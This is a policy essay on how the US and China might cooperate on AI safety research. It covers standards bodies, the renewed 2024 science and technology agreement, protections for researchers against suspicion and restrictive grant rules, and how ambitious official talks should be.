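*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), lists alignment among the subjects suitable for exchange. It describes alignment as making models do what their users intend, which is where safety and commercial value overlap most. Its other suggestion, sharing methods for keeping a model inside a safe environment, is easier to defend. Bucknall and colleagues likewise think evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model carries less risk than evaluating the model itself.

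### How countries negotiate standards

American and Chinese experts can already work together in international standards bodies. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a member proposes a standard, and experts nominated by members draft it and revise it in response to comments. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

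Both countries belong to the committee on AI that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American National Standards Institute provides the committee's secretariat, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. Both countries also belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that writes technical standards and whose main members are governments.

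A three-year standards process is too slow for tests of the newest models, because the tests would be obsolete by the time the standard appeared. It is better suited to definitions, reporting formats and basic testing procedures.

The security objection is that countries use standards to help their own industries. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to adopt international standards instead of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have used these rules to justify making foreign firms in China follow International Telecommunication Union standards that suit Chinese companies, but they consider such abuse the exception. American experts can also resist a bad proposal more easily if they sit on the standards committee, although one country's vote cannot block a draft.

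Standards work also gives individual experts an official reason to take part, because a national body nominates them. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese entities on standards. A scientist who discusses AI testing with Chinese colleagues at a standards meeting would probably attract less suspicion than one who does so at a private workshop.

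China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main network of government testing institutes. The network began in November 2024, with the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others as members, to share research and develop common ways to test advanced models. MacCarthy and Schonander call China's exclusion unfortunate. American officials who see the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence consider excluding China part of its purpose.

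The Chinese government seems not to have said publicly whether it would want to join the network. Chinese institutes formed their own association, CnAISDA, three months after the network's launch. The government has put its diplomatic effort into the United Nations and a proposed world organisation for AI cooperation, where it would not be asking to join a group founded by its rivals.

Exclusion from the network does limited damage to testing. An early joint exercise used two evaluation tools, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Inspect is open source, so a laboratory in Shanghai can run it without being a member. However, the laboratory would miss the discussions about why two institutes got different results from the same test, which are often the most instructive part.

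### The 2024 science and technology agreement

The two governments have an agreement that was meant to make scientific cooperation orderly and safe, signed on 31 January 1979, weeks after they established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a joint commission planned the work, and the partners published the results unless they agreed otherwise. Scientists from other countries could take part by invitation. American and Chinese agencies added about 40 sub-agreements, including some on standards and measurement.

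Critics thought China had gained too much from scientific cooperation with the United States. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to joint projects that China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. In 2019 China cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. Defenders pointed to the benefits of cooperation. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, joint work helped to prevent millions of birth defects and improve the seasonal flu vaccine.

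The US and Chinese governments renewed their science and technology agreement for five years on 13 December 2024, but made it much narrower. It now covers only basic research and excludes work related to developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* (Associated Press) lists AI among those technologies. The earlier version encouraged cooperation between universities, but the new one applies only to work between the governments.

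The renewal did add protection for people. Each government promised its "best efforts" to let the other's scientists enter and leave promptly. CSIS quotes another clause under which neither side "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse" or threaten anyone over joint work, or ban them from leaving the country for it. The Americans had asked for such safeguards because they worried about scholars doing fieldwork in China.

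Few AI safety researchers could rely on any of this. A professor in Boston and an engineer at DeepSeek are not covered because neither works for a government. An evaluator at NIST who met a Chinese government laboratory does work for one, but the subject of the meeting might not be covered. He could argue that a common incident form is not AI development, but the rest of the US government would have to agree. The South China Morning Post reported that the renewal also strengthened other American agencies' review of current and future projects.

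The protections are weak even for the people they cover. The clause uses "should", which is weaker than "shall", and a government that detains a visitor can always deny that the detention was arbitrary. The clause would also do little to help a scientist if a congressman or a newspaper questioned her loyalty.

*The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary on China IPR, a blog about Chinese intellectual property, points out that the agreement protects officials even though private participants are often more vulnerable. It also notes that the English text makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text uses a word for a lower class of rule. This difference might let a minor Chinese rule override what the negotiators agreed about who owns inventions.

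An AI agreement would face the same trouble over what words mean. Kimmel notes that when Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting the country and its technology from foreigners as much as protecting users from the AI.

Even so, both governments signed a text that addresses exit bans and detention, and negotiators could copy that clause into an AI agreement and extend it to invited experts from outside government. CSIS proposes that, in the meantime, universities publicly declare that they will follow the agreement's principles. This weaker remedy might help a scientist's reputation, but it would have no legal force.

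### What would protect a researcher?

Written rules on permitted topics have support in both countries. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Zhao Minghao and a co-author at Fudan University recommend clear boundaries and narrower areas of scientific collaboration. A list of permitted topics would let a scientist show that officials had accepted a subject before she discussed it. But the list could do harm if cautious universities treated unlisted topics as forbidden, much as NeurIPS at first excluded more institutions than the law required. A list of prohibited topics, with everything else allowed, would be safer for researchers but harder for security officials to write.

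Advance legal clearance would address the fear of an investigation more directly. In the earlier invented example, a scientist valued a paper at 10 weeks of her work. She gave it up because ordinary paperwork would take 3 weeks and she counted a 2 percent chance of an investigation as a loss of another 10. If a clearance letter reduced that chance to 0.5 percent, she would count the risk as a loss of 2.5 weeks. The paper would then be worth doing if getting the letter took less than 4.5 weeks of her time, but a slower process would still lead her to give it up.

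American experience suggests that slow approvals are a serious danger. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China unless it obtains an exception. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, quotes an analysis that found the exception procedure "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing such projects, however useful.

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed to go much further. Its draft rule would bar recipients of federal grants from using the money to collaborate with a wide range of countries, including those considered foreign adversaries, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. The rule would also cover projects with many partners, so one Chinese participant could force a federally funded American to leave. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department science official,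 expects that universities would limit their foreign work and ask for exceptions only when absolutely necessary.

The rule is not in force. The Senate has passed a spending measure that blocks it until 11 December, China Daily reported. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has also dropped its plan to follow the proposal for now. A professor planning a joint project for 2027 still cannot be sure she may use her grant for it. If the final rule requires exceptions, applicants would have more certainty if career specialists decided on them by a deadline, using published criteria, than if a political appointee did.

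Government-endorsed delegations give researchers the strongest protection against political suspicion, as the 1958 talks on nuclear testing showed. Chan stressed that a "green light from the top" in Beijing matters for the Chinese side. An American scientist can likewise answer accusations by pointing out that her government endorsed the trip. But a later administration or Congress may treat the trip as a mistake, so she should keep written proof of the endorsement.

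The main objection to state-approved meetings is that people speak less freely when the state has chosen them and will read a report of what they said. Nobody seems to have measured how much approval restrains discussion of AI, and scientists without approval may be even more cautious because they fear trouble at home. To reduce the problem, officials could approve the subject, participants and dates but let the scientists write their own papers. They could also allow private sessions from which nobody may quote a speaker by name.

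Meeting in a third country such as Singapore avoids some of the risks of visiting the other country. An American need not worry that Chinese officers will search her laptop, and a Chinese scientist doesn't need an American visa. But meeting there doesn't help a researcher whose own government won't let him leave or whose employer holds his passport, and officials may still question researchers at the airport on their way home.

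Organisers can publish the agenda, the papers, the source of funding and a list of participants, which makes false accusations easier to disprove. For instance, the transcript of the Sanders panel shows that Xue Lan did not make the criticism of chip controls that a think tank attributed to him. But the transcript did not stop the accusation, and investigators and online critics can use a public list to look up participants. People on temporary visas or with relatives in China may need the option of staying off the list, although critics can then claim that anyone who stays anonymous has something to hide.

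Work limited to published material is the easiest to defend legally. American export rules exempt much openly published research, and China's draft controls on AI technology contain a similar exemption. For example, experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, worked on the May 2024 interim international report on AI safety, which reviewed existing knowledge. But this limit excludes much of what safety researchers most need from one another, such as failed tests and unfixed flaws. The American exemption may also shrink. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science warned that OMB's rule could disqualify federally funded research from it, even when the scientists intended to publish everything.

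None of these protections should give anyone immunity. A cleared participant could still steal files, and a government needs to be able to investigate if there is evidence of theft. A sensible clearance letter would cover only the activity the scientist described. Investigators could not treat the approved meeting as suspicious in itself, but they could still investigate theft, hidden payments and false statements.

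### How much should the talks attempt?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to stay modest. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to explain how they identify and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's, which Sheehan calls a "parallel" approach. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open models.

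The great advantage of exchanging good practice is that it doesn't depend on promises nobody can check. If Chinese researchers learn a better way to test a model and use it, Americans benefit even if the Chinese government concedes nothing. But such an exchange cannot restrain a government or company that understands a risk and decides to take it.

Kimmel also wants to begin with easy exchanges of information, but he wants a working group to build them into closer technical and political cooperation. To choose the group's topics, he asked 13 people to rate 12 candidates for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Seven were former American officials who had dealt with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws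 in open-source software. The other six people were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but the difference between the groups is still informative. The former officials have seen talks with China fail for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as a visit to Taiwan. They may also be judging AI by older disputes, in which the same criminals posed less of a threat to both countries.

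When Kimmel combined value with feasibility, the leading subjects included weapons-related misuse, biosecurity controls and non-state actors. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations in these fields among the more sensitive to share. The two judgements are compatible if governments discuss the threat and their safeguards but keep the test questions secret.

Kimmel describes unnamed critics of talks, who argue that Beijing has little reason to give anything up, gains from delay and wants to look responsible. China has also been slow to enforce earlier promises. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to support commercial hacking "with the intent" of giving their companies an advantage, and neither trusted the other to judge intent. The critics add that Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation and released powerful models that anyone can download.

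This record is a strong reason not to trade chips or model access for a Chinese promise of good behaviour. It is a weaker reason to reject the Brookings plan, which does not depend on promises. Chinese officials could still listen carefully under that plan and offer only slogans in return. The Americans could guard against this by sharing in small steps and stopping if they got nothing useful back.

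People who favor a tough line on China can also support the talks. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants both tighter export controls and a safety dialogue. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he hopes for agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. That makes him more ambitious for the talks than they are. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would instead consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Both plans require each side to verify what the other is doing, and the tools for that are still immature.

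The proposals also differ on who should take part. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest confining the exchange to government experts, which would give every participant official protection but leave out many of the people who build and test the models. Kimmel would have Washington invite public comments from companies, universities and safety groups before the talks, as it did for its new trade board with China. Researchers who commented might have to disclose their names and Chinese contacts on a federal website, so the government should accept confidential comments.
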